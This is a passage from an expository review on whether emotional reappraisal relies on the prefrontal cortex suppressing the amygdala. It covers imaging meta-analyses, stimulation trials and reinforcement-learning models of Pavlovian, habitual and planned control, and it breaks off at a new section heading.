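In a typical experiment, a person in a scanner sees a series of photographs, some neutral and some unpleasant. For each unpleasant picture, researchers ask the person either to respond naturally or to reinterpret the scene so that it seems less bad. For example, someone who sees people weeping outside a church might decide that the people are at a wedding rather than a funeral. The person then rates how bad they feel.

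The main comparison is between reappraising unpleasant pictures and only viewing them. A second comparison, between viewing unpleasant and neutral pictures, shows which regions respond to the unpleasantness.

Reappraisal fits the definition of a deliberative process well, since people have to keep the goal in mind while they think of a new interpretation. Okon-Singer and colleagues describe evidence that reappraisal depends on working memory. In *Does emotion regulation engage the same neural circuit as working memory?*, Lee and Xue (2018) point out that imaging researchers had tended to infer this link without testing it.

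In 2002, Kevin Ochsner and his colleagues published one of the first scanning studies of reappraisal. Fifteen women reported less negative emotion when they reappraised very unpleasant photographs. Parts of their lateral and medial prefrontal cortex became more active, while the amygdala and the medial orbitofrontal cortex became less active. One would expect this pattern if a deliberative system were restraining an emotional one.

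In 2014, Jason Buhle and colleagues combined 48 studies and found a similar pattern. Reappraisal increased activity in the dorsolateral, ventrolateral and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and the lateral temporal cortex. It reduced activity in the amygdala on both sides. *Executive and semantic processes in reappraisal of negative stimuli*, a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 437 people, found more activity in many of the same regions and less in the left amygdala.

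These meta-analyses are better at showing where changes occur than how often they occur. They pool the coordinates of the peaks that each paper reports, so a study in which the amygdala did not change contributes no peak there. In an ordinary meta-analysis, that study would instead lower the average effect. In the smaller analysis, only 13 studies contributed peaks for decreases in activity. *Reappraisal-related downregulation of amygdala BOLD activation occurs only during the late trial window* (Pierce et al., 2022) describes the prefrontal increases as consistent across the literature and the amygdala decrease as less so.

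### How could the dlPFC reach the amygdala?

Few nerve fibres run directly between the dlPFC and the amygdala, so if the dlPFC restrains the amygdala, it probably does so through other regions. *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*, a review of research relevant to post-traumatic stress disorder, says only that prefrontal control regions act on the amygdala "via various potential pathways". Researchers have proposed two main pathways.

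In the first route, the dlPFC would activate the vmPFC, which would excite the inhibitory cells that hold back the CeA. The idea comes partly from research on extinction, in which an animal stops fearing a tone that no longer predicts a shock. This would be restraint in the ordinary sense, because the amygdala would react strongly if another region did not prevent it.

The second route runs through the temporal cortex, which helps people recognise what they see and understand what it means, and which sends many fibres to the amygdala. Here the lateral prefrontal cortex would help a person choose a new interpretation, such as seeing the mourners as wedding guests, and the temporal cortex would then represent the scene differently. The amygdala would receive a less alarming signal and so respond less, without anything having suppressed it.

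Buhle's results fit the second route better, because reappraisal consistently activated the lateral temporal cortex but not the vmPFC. The smaller meta-analysis also found a cluster of activity in the left temporal cortex, about twice the size of the one in the left dlPFC. This evidence is indirect, since activity in a region along a proposed route does not show that a signal travelled that route. Under either route, the amygdala should respond less during reappraisal, so neither explains reappraisal well if the amygdala's response does not change.

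### An amygdala that did not change

Ke Bo, Tor Wager and colleagues challenged the standard view in 2024 by analyzing two datasets, of 182 and 176 people. Peter Gianaros had collected the scans at the University of Pittsburgh (Dartmouth, 2024, *Dartmouth Researchers Map How the Brain Regulates Emotions*).

The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. An ordinary significance test that finds no effect leaves it unclear whether the effect is absent or the study was too small. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means that the data are ten times as probable if the effect is absent as if it is present. With this method, the researchers could look for regions that reappraisal leaves alone as well as regions that it changes. They found four patterns:

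| Regions | Viewing unpleasant pictures | Reappraising them |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal cortex | No change | More active |
| Parts of the frontal and parietal cortex and insula | More active | More active still |
| Amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal grey | More active | No change |
| Parts of the posterior cortex | More active | Less active |

Reappraisal therefore did reduce some of the brain's response to unpleasant pictures, but in the cortex and not in the amygdala.

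The analysis might have missed a change in the amygdala by treating its response too simply. Most fMRI studies assume that blood oxygen rises and falls in a standard curve after each picture, and estimate only the curve's height. They also tend to average over the whole amygdala. If reappraisal reduced an otherwise steady response by 30 per cent, but only in the last third of the trial, the average over the trial would fall by 10 per cent, which is easy to miss.

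Bo, Wager and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Dissociation of Human Amygdala Response to Negative Affect*, dealt with both problems. They used finite impulse response modelling, which estimates the signal separately at each time point after the picture appears, so it does not assume that the response has a particular shape. They applied it to seven amygdala subregions from two standard atlases, in 358 people from two datasets.

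Six of the seven subregions had prolonged responses to unpleasant pictures, but the timing differed. The laterobasal part, which roughly corresponds to the BLA, and the superficial part peaked early, while the picture was still on the screen. The centromedial part, which includes the CeA, stayed active after the picture had gone, while people rated their feelings. An algorithm that grouped points in the amygdala by their time courses alone produced four clusters that largely matched the known anatomy.

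This order resembles the flow of signals from the BLA to the CeA in rats, but those signals take a fraction of a second and the delays here are much longer. The late activity may instead reflect lasting bodily arousal, or the act of judging one's own feelings.

Reappraisal lowered people's ratings of negative emotion but did not reliably change the size or shape of the amygdala's response. The centromedial part of the amygdala was still active when people reported feeling better, which is the result hardest to reconcile with the two-system hypothesis. If deliberation had worked by restraining automatic defensive reactions, activity there should have fallen.

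The 358 people appear to be the same as in the 2024 analysis, since the two earlier samples add up to that number. The newer study rules out some explanations for the first result, but it is therefore not an independent replication.

### A larger group of studies

Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, provide some of the missing replication. They brought together 40 datasets with up to 2,175 people, mainly to test whether brain activity shows how good someone is at reappraisal. They also measured the average effect of reappraisal in the four largest samples, which total 730 people. Two of these samples seem to be the ones Bo and colleagues used, but the other two add 374 people.

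The table gives the average changes in standard deviations. The "control network" is a set of regions, many of them prefrontal, that earlier research linked to regulating emotion. The "negative-emotion pattern" is a pattern of activity across the brain that an earlier machine-learning model used to predict people's ratings of negative emotion.

| | Unpleasant minus neutral pictures | Reappraising minus viewing |
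|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Control network | +0.22 | +0.37 |
| Control network, without one unusual sample | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Negative-emotion pattern (three samples) | +0.69 | +0.15 |

The amygdala data were about 33 times as probable if reappraisal had no effect as if it had one. But the amygdala's response to unpleasant pictures was small, and halving it would have lowered activity by just 0.08 standard deviations, a change that only the largest studies could reliably detect. The result is strong evidence against a large average reduction in tasks like these, and weaker evidence against a small one.

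The control network was also active when people only viewed unpleasant pictures. The evidence that it was more active during reappraisal depended heavily on one sample, collected during the first COVID-19 outbreak, and was inconclusive without that sample. These findings make it harder to describe the network's regions as a separate system that intervenes after an emotion has started. The regions may help people work out what a picture means whether or not they are trying to change how they feel.

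The negative-emotion pattern became stronger during reappraisal, when it should have weakened. It may partly reflect effort or attention. People who have been trying to feel better may also say that they do because they think the researchers expect it. Ratings alone cannot rule this out, although the reduced activity in the posterior cortex suggests that reappraisal changed more than what people said.

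Sicorello and colleagues also compared individuals. People whose amygdala activity fell more reported more relief, but the correlation was only 0.08, so one measure accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the other. Activity in the control network was unrelated to how much relief people reported.

Comparing individuals is a poor test of whether the dlPFC restrains the amygdala. People with a stronger amygdala response during reappraisal tended to have stronger responses almost everywhere, including in the dlPFC. Of more than 170,000 points in the brain, only one showed the opposite relationship. Differences in blood vessels could make one person's whole brain appear more responsive than another's, which would hide any inverse relationship between the two regions. Sicorello and colleagues mention recent large studies that did link people's emotional functioning to changes in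 the connections between the amygdala and prefrontal regions, including the dlPFC, during reappraisal.

### Stimulating the dlPFC

Brain stimulation can test whether the dlPFC is able to affect the amygdala. In a small trial published in 2019, Maria Ironside and colleagues applied electrical stimulation to the dlPFC of women with high anxiety. Each woman had one real and one sham session, in random order. After each session, she did a task in the scanner that required her to ignore threatening faces.

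In the 16 women whose data the researchers analysed, real stimulation reduced the amygdala's response to the faces (p = 0.04) and increased activity in cortical regions that control attention. The women also did the task 12 per cent more accurately. The reported p-value for accuracy was also 0.04, but the test statistic (t = 1.94) gives that value only in a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.07. The results were promising, but they were close to the threshold for statistical significance and came from very few people.

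Tate Poplin, Ironside and colleagues then ran a larger trial, in which they gave 101 people with both depression and anxiety a single 30-minute session of real or sham stimulation (Elsevier, *Study Revealed Brain Stimulation May Improve Attention but Also Heighten Threat Sensitivity*, 2026). Participants had to identify letters printed over fearful or neutral faces, in an easy and a hard version of the task (Petrova, *Unexpected study results complicate the use of brain stimulation for anxiety*, 2026).

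The stimulation made people faster and more accurate, and increased activity in the inferior frontal gyrus in the hard version. But it did not reduce the amygdala's response to fearful faces, and in the easy version the amygdala became more active. While waiting for an unpredictable shock, people who had received real stimulation also blinked more strongly at bursts of noise and reported more anxiety.

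The improved performance suggests that the current affected the brain, so a failure of the method is unlikely to explain why amygdala activity did not fall. The smaller trial compared each woman with herself, which removes much of the variation between people, so the two trials are less unequal than their sizes suggest. The patients in the second trial were also depressed and may have responded differently for that reason.

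Studies with magnetic stimulation give some support to this last idea. *Concurrent TMS-fMRI*, a review of studies that combined stimulation with scanning, describes an experiment in which pulses to the dlPFC reduced amygdala activity in healthy people but not in people with depression. In another, pulses to the right dlPFC reduced activity in the left amygdala of people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Patients with larger reductions benefited more from exposure therapy, which helps people confront what they fear.

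Stimulating a neighbouring region, the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, can also affect the amygdala. *Next-Generation Neuromodulation for Anxiety* reports that this stimulation changed the amygdala's signal in 45 healthy people, and interprets the effect as indirect. *The Effects of Functionally Guided, Connectivity-Based rTMS on Amygdala Activation*, a small pilot study that based the stimulation site on each person's brain connections, also reports encouraging results but calls for larger studies.

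Together, these experiments make it likely that signals from the lateral prefrontal cortex can reach the amygdala and sometimes reduce its activity, but they do not show that more dlPFC activity makes people calmer. Balderston, Beydler and colleagues (2019), in *Mechanistic link between right prefrontal cortical activity and anxious arousal*, stimulated the right dlPFC of healthy people and found that threat then increased their startle more, the opposite of what they had expected. *Interleaved TMS/fMRI shows that threat decreases dlPFC-mediated top-down regulation of emotion processing* cites evidence that slow pulses, which probably reduce activity in the right dlPFC, lowered anxiety in people with depression and anxiety. It also found that the dlPFC's influence is weaker under threat.

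*Distinct prefrontal lateralization in placebo and reappraisal* (2025) concludes that reappraisal mainly uses the left dlPFC, along with the ventrolateral and dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, while placebo treatments mainly use the right dlPFC. Stimulating the right dlPFC may therefore reveal little about reappraisal. Ignoring a face while looking for a letter is also a different task from deciding that the face belongs to an actor.

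### Reconciling the results

Differences in timing could explain some of the disagreement about the amygdala. Pierce and colleagues found that reappraisal reduced its activity only late in the trial, which a standard analysis might miss. But Bo and colleagues found no reliable change, even though they looked at each subregion separately and used a method that should have revealed a late reduction. Trials in this field last from 4 to 30 seconds, so perhaps people in some experiments had more time to find a convincing interpretation.

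Okon-Singer and colleagues note that looking away from something distressing is a powerful way to reduce amygdala activity. Someone who imagines a happier story may also stop looking at the wound in the photograph, so researchers who don't track eye movements could mistake the effect of looking away for the effect of thinking differently. Studies also differ in how strongly their pictures affect people, and a weak response leaves little to reduce.

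Small samples probably made the early reductions look larger than they were. The median study in an earlier review of individual differences in reappraisal had 25 people. With that many people, an average reduction must be at least 0.41 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true reduction were 0.1 standard deviations, every study that detected it would overestimate it at least fourfold. Studies that found no reduction would have had less to report, and the coordinate-based meta-analyses could not correct for this.

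Sicorello and colleagues suggest that the amygdala may respond to how much something matters, and that reappraisal can change what a situation means to a person, making it feel less negative without making it proportionally less important. A film viewer who remembers that the blood is fake may feel less horrified but watch just as closely. This would explain why the ratings and the posterior cortex changed while the amygdala did not. However, the amygdala does track moment-to-moment changes in a person's negative feelings, so its response must depend at least partly on whether something is good or bad.

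The small-sample explanation and the explanation based on meaning are compatible, and together they fit the evidence better than the idea that the dlPFC routinely suppresses the amygdala. People still use reappraisal deliberately to change an emotional reaction, but they may do so mainly by reaching a different evaluation of the picture, with the help of regions that also evaluate it when people aren't trying to regulate their reaction. Reappraisal would then be closer to an integrated process than to one system suppressing another.

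To test this, researchers could disrupt the left dlPFC while people reappraise very unpleasant pictures, and measure their ratings of how they feel, their eye movements and their amygdala activity. If the dlPFC works by restraining the amygdala, disruption should make people feel worse and increase the amygdala's response. If the dlPFC instead helps people find a new interpretation, disruption should make them feel worse even when the amygdala's response stays the same.

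## Learning models with reflexes, habits and plans

Reinforcement learning is the mathematical study of how animals or machines can learn from rewards and punishments. Its models classify decisions by how the learner works out the value of an action, not by whether the decision is emotional or rational. They support about half of the two-system hypothesis. Some causal evidence suggests that the dlPFC helps people plan, but the main alternative to planning in these models is habit, which depends mostly on the striatum rather than the amygdala. The amygdala contributes to reflexes and plans, and perhaps to the choice between ways of learning.

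*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) introduced the model that shaped this research. In the model, the brain seeks reward through both habits and plans, which differ only in how the reward is estimated. Following a habit can work better than planning, because planning takes time and can go wrong. Daw, Niv and Dayan contrasted their model with accounts in which emotional impulses interfere with a rational prefrontal controller.

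### Three ways to value an action

A model-free learner keeps one number for each action and adjusts it after every result:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha(r - Q)$$

Q is the stored value of the action, r is the reward that followed it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference r – Q is called the reward prediction error, and the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrain resembles it. If α = 0.2 and each press of a lever delivers a reward of 1, the value of pressing the lever rises from 0 to 0.2 after the first press and to 0.36 after the second. Q does not record what the reward was, so the learner cannot tell from it whether the lever produced food or water.

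A model-based learner calculates the value when it needs it:

$$Q(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\,V(s)$$

Here P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome s, and V(s) is how good that outcome would be now. If a lever delivers a food pellet 80 per cent of the time and a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat, pressing is worth 0.8. If the rat has just eaten and a pellet is worth only 0.1, the value of pressing immediately falls to 0.08, without further experience of the lever. The disadvantage is that when a reward lies several actions away, the learner has to work through a branching tree of possibilities, which Kool et al. (2018) describe as inevitably slower and more demanding than looking up a stored value.

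A Pavlovian response adds a push that does not depend on what the action earns. One simple way to write it is

$$W(\text{approach}) = Q(\text{approach}) + \pi V(\text{cue})$$

where V(cue) is the good or bad outcome that a cue predicts and π is the strength of the built-in reaction. A positive V(cue) favours approach, and a negative one favours withdrawal.

*Emotion, Decision Making, and the Amygdala* (Seymour and Dolan, 2008) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in front of a food cart that moved in the same direction as the chick at twice the speed. A chick that ran towards the food drove it away, and a chick that backed off would have brought it closer. The chicks never learned to back off. If approaching earns 0, retreating earns 1, the sight of food is worth 1 and π is 1.2, then approach totals 0 + 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 and retreat totals 1. The chick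 therefore approaches, however well it has learned what each action earns.

Pavlovian responses are usually sensible, as when an animal freezes or flees from a predator. Hershberger had to build an unnatural cart to make approaching food a mistake. Seymour and Dolan suspect that people notice Pavlovian responses mainly when they cause trouble.

### Making a reward worthless

A hungry rat that presses a lever might be doing it to get the food, or might only be repeating what worked before. The psychologist Edward Tolman favoured the first explanation and Edward Thorndike the second. As Drummond and Niv (2020) explain, a rat that no longer wants the food should press less if Tolman was right, but carry on pressing if Thorndike was.

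Researchers test this by devaluing the reward. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat its fill of that food or make it ill after it eats some. They then give it the lever again and count the presses. The lever delivers no food during this test, because a rat that received the unwanted food could learn a new model-free value from it.

The result depends on practice. After moderate training, rats press much less for a devalued food, so they must be taking the outcome into account. After long training on a single lever, they press about as much as before. Daw, Niv and Dayan describe what happens when researchers damage different parts of the brain:

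| Damage | Effect on lever pressing after devaluation |
|---|---|
| Dorsolateral striatum, or its dopamine supply | Rats press less even after long training, as if no habit had formed |
| Prelimbic cortex, dorsomedial striatum or BLA | Rats keep pressing even after moderate training |
| Infralimbic cortex | Rats with long training press less again |

An integrated process can't easily explain why damage to one set of regions removes the habit and leaves the plan, while damage to another does the reverse. But the division does not match the two-system hypothesis. The BLA and the prelimbic cortex both support planning. The BLA's role is consistent with the finding that monkeys with amygdala damage kept choosing food they no longer wanted. The infralimbic cortex is part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, yet it seems to help habits keep control of behavior. Anatomists also disagree about whether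 the prelimbic cortex is the rat's equivalent of the dlPFC.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes the value of a reward once. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task for people that repeats a similar test on every trial. The player first chooses between A and B. A leads to situation X 70 per cent of the time and to situation Y 30 per cent, and B does the reverse. In X or Y, the player makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

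To keep the arithmetic short, let X and Y each have a single value and leave out the second choice. All values start at 0.5, and α is 0.5. The player picks A, lands in Y, which is unusual, and wins a reward of 1. The model-free rule credits the action that came before the win:

$$Q_{MF}(A) = 0.5 + 0.5(1 - 0.5) = 0.75 \qquad Q_{MF}(B) = 0.50$$

For a model-based learner, the win raises the value of Y to 0.75 and leaves X at 0.5. The values of the first choice are then

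$$Q_{MB}(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$$

$$Q_{MB}(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

A habit would lead the player to choose A again. A plan favours B, because B is the more reliable way back to Y. The two methods disagree only after a rare transition:

| After choosing A | Model-free values (A, B) | Model-based values (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| X, win | 0.75, 0.50: repeat A | 0.675, 0.575: repeat A |
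| X, no win | 0.25, 0.50: switch | 0.325, 0.425: switch |
| Y, win | 0.75, 0.50: repeat A | 0.575, 0.675: switch |
| Y, no win | 0.25, 0.50: switch | 0.425, 0.325: repeat A |

A player might also use both. If w is the weight on the model-based values, then after the unusual win

$$Q(A) = 0.575w + 0.75(1 - w) = 0.75 - 0.175w$$

$$Q(B) = 0.675w + 0.50(1 - w) = 0.50 + 0.175w$$

Option B becomes the better choice when 0.35w is greater than 0.25, or when w is above about 0.71, so a player who plans slightly more than half the time would still tend to repeat A.

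Real players do not always take the option with the higher value, so the models turn the difference into a probability:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta[Q(A) - Q(B)]}}$$

With β = 5, the player repeats A 78 per cent of the time when w = 0, half the time when w = 0.71 and 38 per cent of the time when w = 1. How often someone repeats a choice changes gradually with the weight, so researchers need many trials to estimate w.

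Daw, Gershman and colleagues tested 17 healthy adults on 201 trials each. People were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win (p < 0.00000001), as the model-free rule predicts. The effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare (p < 0.00005), which only a model-based calculation predicts. At the individual level, 14 of the 17 showed the first effect, 10 showed the second and seven showed both.

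The median weight on the model-based values was 0.39, and the middle half of the group had weights between 0.29 and 0.59. At the median weight, the unusual win in the example makes A worth 0.68 and B worth 0.57. Later studies have often found a mixture too, and *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* lists more than a dozen in which a combined model explained people's choices better than either method alone. The weight varies a good deal, and it averaged 0.63 in *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a 2025 study of alcohol use disorder.

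While the participants played in an fMRI scanner, activity in their ventral striatum reflected both model-free and model-based value. The model-based part was larger in people whose choices depended more on planning (r² = 0.28). Researchers had assumed that this region carried a purely model-free prediction error, and Daw, Gershman and colleagues took the result as a challenge to the idea of a separate model-free learner. They suggested that the brain might use its plans to train its habits, so that a person could later repeat a planned action without planning it again. The two methods could then remain distinct but share results much earlier than if they only competed once each had a finished answer.

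### Which method decides?

If the brain has several systems for valuing an action, it needs a way to choose between their estimates. In the model of Daw, Niv and Dayan, each system estimates a value and its uncertainty, and the animal uses the less uncertain estimate. For example, if planning values pressing a lever at 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, and the habit system values it at 0.5 with a variance of 0.03, the animal acts on the value of 0.8. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds, so a bet on a coin known to be fair is risky, but its value is not uncertain.

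Early in training, planning is more certain because it makes better use of each experience. In the two-step example, one win in Y changed the model-based values of both A and B, but only the model-free value of A. The stored values become more certain with practice. Daw, Niv and Dayan also assume that each extra step of looking ahead adds some noise to planning, which practice does not remove. After long training, the stored value of an action two steps from the food is therefore more certain than the planned value, and a habit takes over.

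The same reasoning explains two exceptions. Rats with long training on two actions that earn two different foods still respond to devaluation. Their experience is spread over more possibilities, so the stored values never become certain enough. Rats also tend to remain sensitive to devaluation in the last action before the reward, such as putting their heads into the food tray, because that action requires less looking ahead. There is less evidence for this second exception. The simulations reproduced these patterns, but the researchers did not try to match the exact numbers of responses.

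Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural Computations Underlying Arbitration between Model-Based and Model-free Learning*, proposed that the brain tracks how reliable each system's recent predictions have been. For habits, the relevant error is the reward prediction error. For plans, it is the state prediction error, which measures how surprising the new situation is:

$$\text{state prediction error} = 1 - P(s \mid a)$$

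In the two-step example, landing in Y after choosing A gives a state prediction error of 1 – 0.3 = 0.7, and the win gives a reward prediction error of 1 – 0.5 = 0.5. Y should follow A three times in ten, so one surprise does not mean that the player has misunderstood the task, and the arbitrator has to use the history of errors. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity*, which applies the theory to obsessive-compulsive disorder, describes how the arbitrator estimates the uncertainty of planning by Bayesian inference from past state prediction errors, and the uncertainty of habits from the size of past reward prediction errors. Control then shifts towards whichever system has been more reliable. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* applies the same scheme to people learning to avoid pain.

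An arbitrator that uses prediction errors needs little extra computation, because both systems already need those errors to learn. If deciding whether to plan took as much calculation as planning, habits would save the brain no work. Prediction errors could also explain what makes deliberation start, which is De Neys's switch problem. A person could begin to plan because their habits have recently been failing, before they have a plan for the present choice that conflicts with those habits.

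Lee and colleagues found signals related to reliability in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain. When planning was in control, these regions were less strongly connected with areas that compute model-free values, so the arbitrator may work by suppressing habits. This resembles the restraint that two-system theorists have in mind, although it involves other parts of the prefrontal cortex and acts on habits. Reliability is probably not the only influence on the arbitrator. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, found that people planned more as a task became more complex, but fell back on model-free learning when it was both complex and uncertain.

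### Disrupting the dlPFC

Brain imaging has connected the dlPFC with planning. For example, *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning* found state prediction errors in the dlPFC and insula of 28 people, and reward prediction errors in the ventral striatum. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) combined the two-step task with magnetic stimulation to test whether planning depends on the dlPFC.

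The researchers tested 25 people on three days. Before each session, they gave the participants bursts of pulses that reduce activity in the cortex for at least 20 minutes. They aimed the coil at the right dlPFC on one day, the left dlPFC on another, and the top of the head, as a control, on the third.

| Compared with the control site | Model-based influence | Model-free influence |
|---|---|---|
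| Right dlPFC | Lower (p = 0.01) | No significant change (p = 0.20) |
| Left dlPFC | No significant change (p = 0.89) | No significant change (p = 0.52) |

Disrupting the right dlPFC therefore made people plan less without clearly strengthening their habits. This suggests that the region helps to produce plans, because if it mainly restrained habits, one would expect the model-free influence to have grown.

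Several details make the result less secure. The effects of stimulating the right and left sides did not differ significantly (p = 0.13), so the experiment cannot show that only the right side matters. After stimulation of the left side, people with a smaller working memory depended less on planning relative to habit (r = 0.53), and Smittenaar and colleagues had no firm explanation for this. Planning in the two-step task also requires remembering the last transition and the last reward, so stimulation could have disrupted that memory rather than the comparison of future outcomes.

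In a follow-up, *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (2014), Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues tried to improve planning by making the right dlPFC more excitable. Twenty-two people received a weak electric current or a sham treatment in two sessions. They found no effect of the current on model-based or model-free control. The researchers estimated that the study had at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, so it could quite easily have missed one.

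Even so, the 2013 experiment is some of the best evidence that the dlPFC plays the role the two-system hypothesis requires. Unlike the stimulation experiments on unfair offers, it used a task in which deliberate choices leave a specific pattern in the data, so the researchers did not have to guess which answers were deliberate. However, the dlPFC does not plan alone. Wang, Howard and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Stimulation of an Orbitofrontal Network Disrupts Decisions*, found that stimulating a network centred on the orbitofrontal cortex impaired choices that required people to infer an outcome, but not choices based on outcomes they had experienced.

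### What the amygdala contributes

Seymour and Dolan assign the amygdala the Pavlovian part of the model, but they say it does more than trigger reflexes. Other systems can use the value a cue acquires to learn new actions. If a light has regularly come before food, for example, an animal will learn to press a lever that turns on the light, even if no food follows.

Cues also affect actions that an animal already knows. The effect can be general, when a cue for one reward motivates the animal to work harder for rewards of any kind. It can also be specific, as when a cue for food makes a hungry and thirsty animal choose the lever for food over the lever for water. In 2005, Laura Corbit and Bernard Balleine found that rats with damage to the CeA lost the general effect, while rats with damage to the BLA lost the specific one.

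An earlier experiment by Simon Killcross and colleagues found a similar division for fear. Normal rats slow down when they notice a cue for a shock, and they avoid a lever that produces the cue. Damage to the CeA weakened the general slowing, and damage to the BLA weakened the avoidance of that lever. Together with the devaluation experiments, these results connect the BLA with what an outcome is worth and the CeA with how strongly the animal is motivated overall. Van Honk and colleagues used a related division in moral judgement to explain why patients with BLA damage refuse to sacrifice one person for many.

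Information about outcomes does not always lead to wise choices. If hungry rats learn that a cue predicts food, the cue can later make them eat when they are full. Damage to the BLA, but not to the CeA, eliminates this effect. The BLA can therefore contribute to overeating as well as to flexible choice, so neither "rational" nor "impulsive" is a good label for it.

Prévost, McNamee and colleagues (2013) provide human evidence in *Evidence for Model-based Computations in the Human Amygdala during Pavlovian Conditioning*. People in a high-resolution scanner saw pictures that were followed by a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant drink 60 per cent of the time. After a number of trials, the two pictures in a pair swapped outcomes. A model-free learner has to unlearn each picture's old value gradually, whereas a learner that knows about the swaps can revise both values together as soon as it suspects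 a swap.

A model that included the swaps explained activity in the amygdala better than three model-free rules. The probability that it was the most common model among the participants was about 0.93 for the pleasant drinks and 0.94 for the unpleasant ones. Expected value was related to activity in the basolateral amygdala for pleasant drinks and in the central-medial amygdala for unpleasant ones. Activity in the central-medial amygdala also reflected how precise the prediction was for both kinds of drink.

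This result complicates the idea that Pavlovian learning is simple. The reaction to a cue may be automatic even though the prediction behind it comes from a model of how the world works. The evidence that people anticipated the swaps comes only from the brain scans. Reaction times could not show this, because a simpler model without knowledge of the swaps predicted almost the same values (correlation 0.99). *Evidence for model-based encoding of Pavlovian contingencies in the human brain* (Pauli, Gentile and colleagues, 2019) later reported that parts of the striatum represent which stimulus follows which, so the amygdala may not be the only region involved in this kind of learning.

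The amygdala might also help the brain choose between ways of learning. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (Woo, Costa and colleagues, 2025) analysed choices by four monkeys with amygdala damage, three with damage to the ventral striatum and up to six healthy ones. The monkeys repeatedly chose between two pictures, one on each side of a screen. In some blocks of trials, one picture brought a reward more often wherever it appeared, while in others, one side did so whichever picture was there. The monkeys had to work out which rule applied, and the better option changed partway through each block.

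Damage to the ventral striatum clearly impaired performance only when the picture mattered, whereas damage to the amygdala impaired it under both rules. According to the model that best fitted the choices, healthy monkeys moved more quickly towards the way of learning that suited the block than towards the wrong one, while monkeys without an amygdala moved towards either at about the same rate. This suggests that the amygdala helps an animal work out which of its own predictions to trust, a role quite unlike producing an impulse. The experiment does not show that the amygdala decides between habits and plans, because both ways of learning depend on past rewards and neither involves planning.

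With habits placed in the striatum, the models need at least three systems:

| | Source of the value | Regions with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reflex (Pavlovian) | What a cue predicts, with a built-in reaction | CeA, BLA, ventral striatum |
| Habit (model-free) | Rewards that followed the action before | Dorsolateral striatum |
| Plan (model-based) | Predicted outcomes and what they are worth now | dlPFC, orbitofrontal cortex, dorsomedial striatum, BLA |

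*Multiplicity of control in the basal ganglia* (Bornstein and Daw, 2011) separates reflexes, habits and plans in the same way. Seymour and Dolan mention a possible fourth system, in which an animal recalls a particular occasion when an action was rewarded and repeats that action. The BLA appears in two rows of the table and the dlPFC in one, so contrasting the amygdala with the dlPFC leaves out the striatum and treats two functions of the BLA as one.

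### One objective for habits and plans

In a rival account, habits and plans both follow from a single objective. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, start from the problem of coping with new situations. In machine learning, a system that describes its past experience compactly tends to predict better, because it has picked out the regularities and ignored the accidents. Moskovitz and colleagues apply this idea to behaviour. Their agent tries to maximise

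$$E_\pi[R] - \lambda\,[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)]$$

π now stands for the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and E[R] is the expected reward. The second policy, π₀, is a default. L(π₀) measures how complicated the default is, and L(π | π₀) measures how far the agent's behaviour departs from it. The constant λ determines how much simplicity matters compared with reward.

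The last term penalizes overriding a strong habit more than overriding a weak one. Suppose the default picks A 90 per cent of the time, but the situation calls for picking B 90 per cent of the time. Departing from the default requires about 2.5 bits of information, compared with about 0.5 bits if the default were evenly divided between A and B. The agent should override a strong habit only when the extra reward outweighs the extra penalty.

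The researchers built the agent from two identical neural networks that received the same information, but penalised complexity only in the one they called the default. When they trained the agent on a version of the two-step task, some settings produced a default network that behaved like a model-free learner and a controlling network that behaved like a model-based one. Removing the controlling network made the agent's choices less model-based, much as disrupting the right dlPFC did in people. Across many other settings, the agent showed the mixed pattern usual in human data.

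The same agent reproduced several other findings. The longer it had earned rewards for one action, the more slowly it gave that action up when the rewards no longer depended on it. In the Stroop task, where people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, its default was to read the word. A 2024 version of the work, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, also includes the two-step simulation.

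The theory explains why a brain might have both habits and plans, which most dual-system accounts simply assume. It does not quite replace two systems with one, because the researchers built two networks into the agent and training determined how they divided the work. The controlling network always makes the final choice, so the theory is closer to default and correction than to a competition between equals. The simulations reproduce broad patterns of behaviour, but they do not include an amygdala or Pavlovian responses, and Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the theory on conflicts of self-control.

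### Doubts about the two-step task

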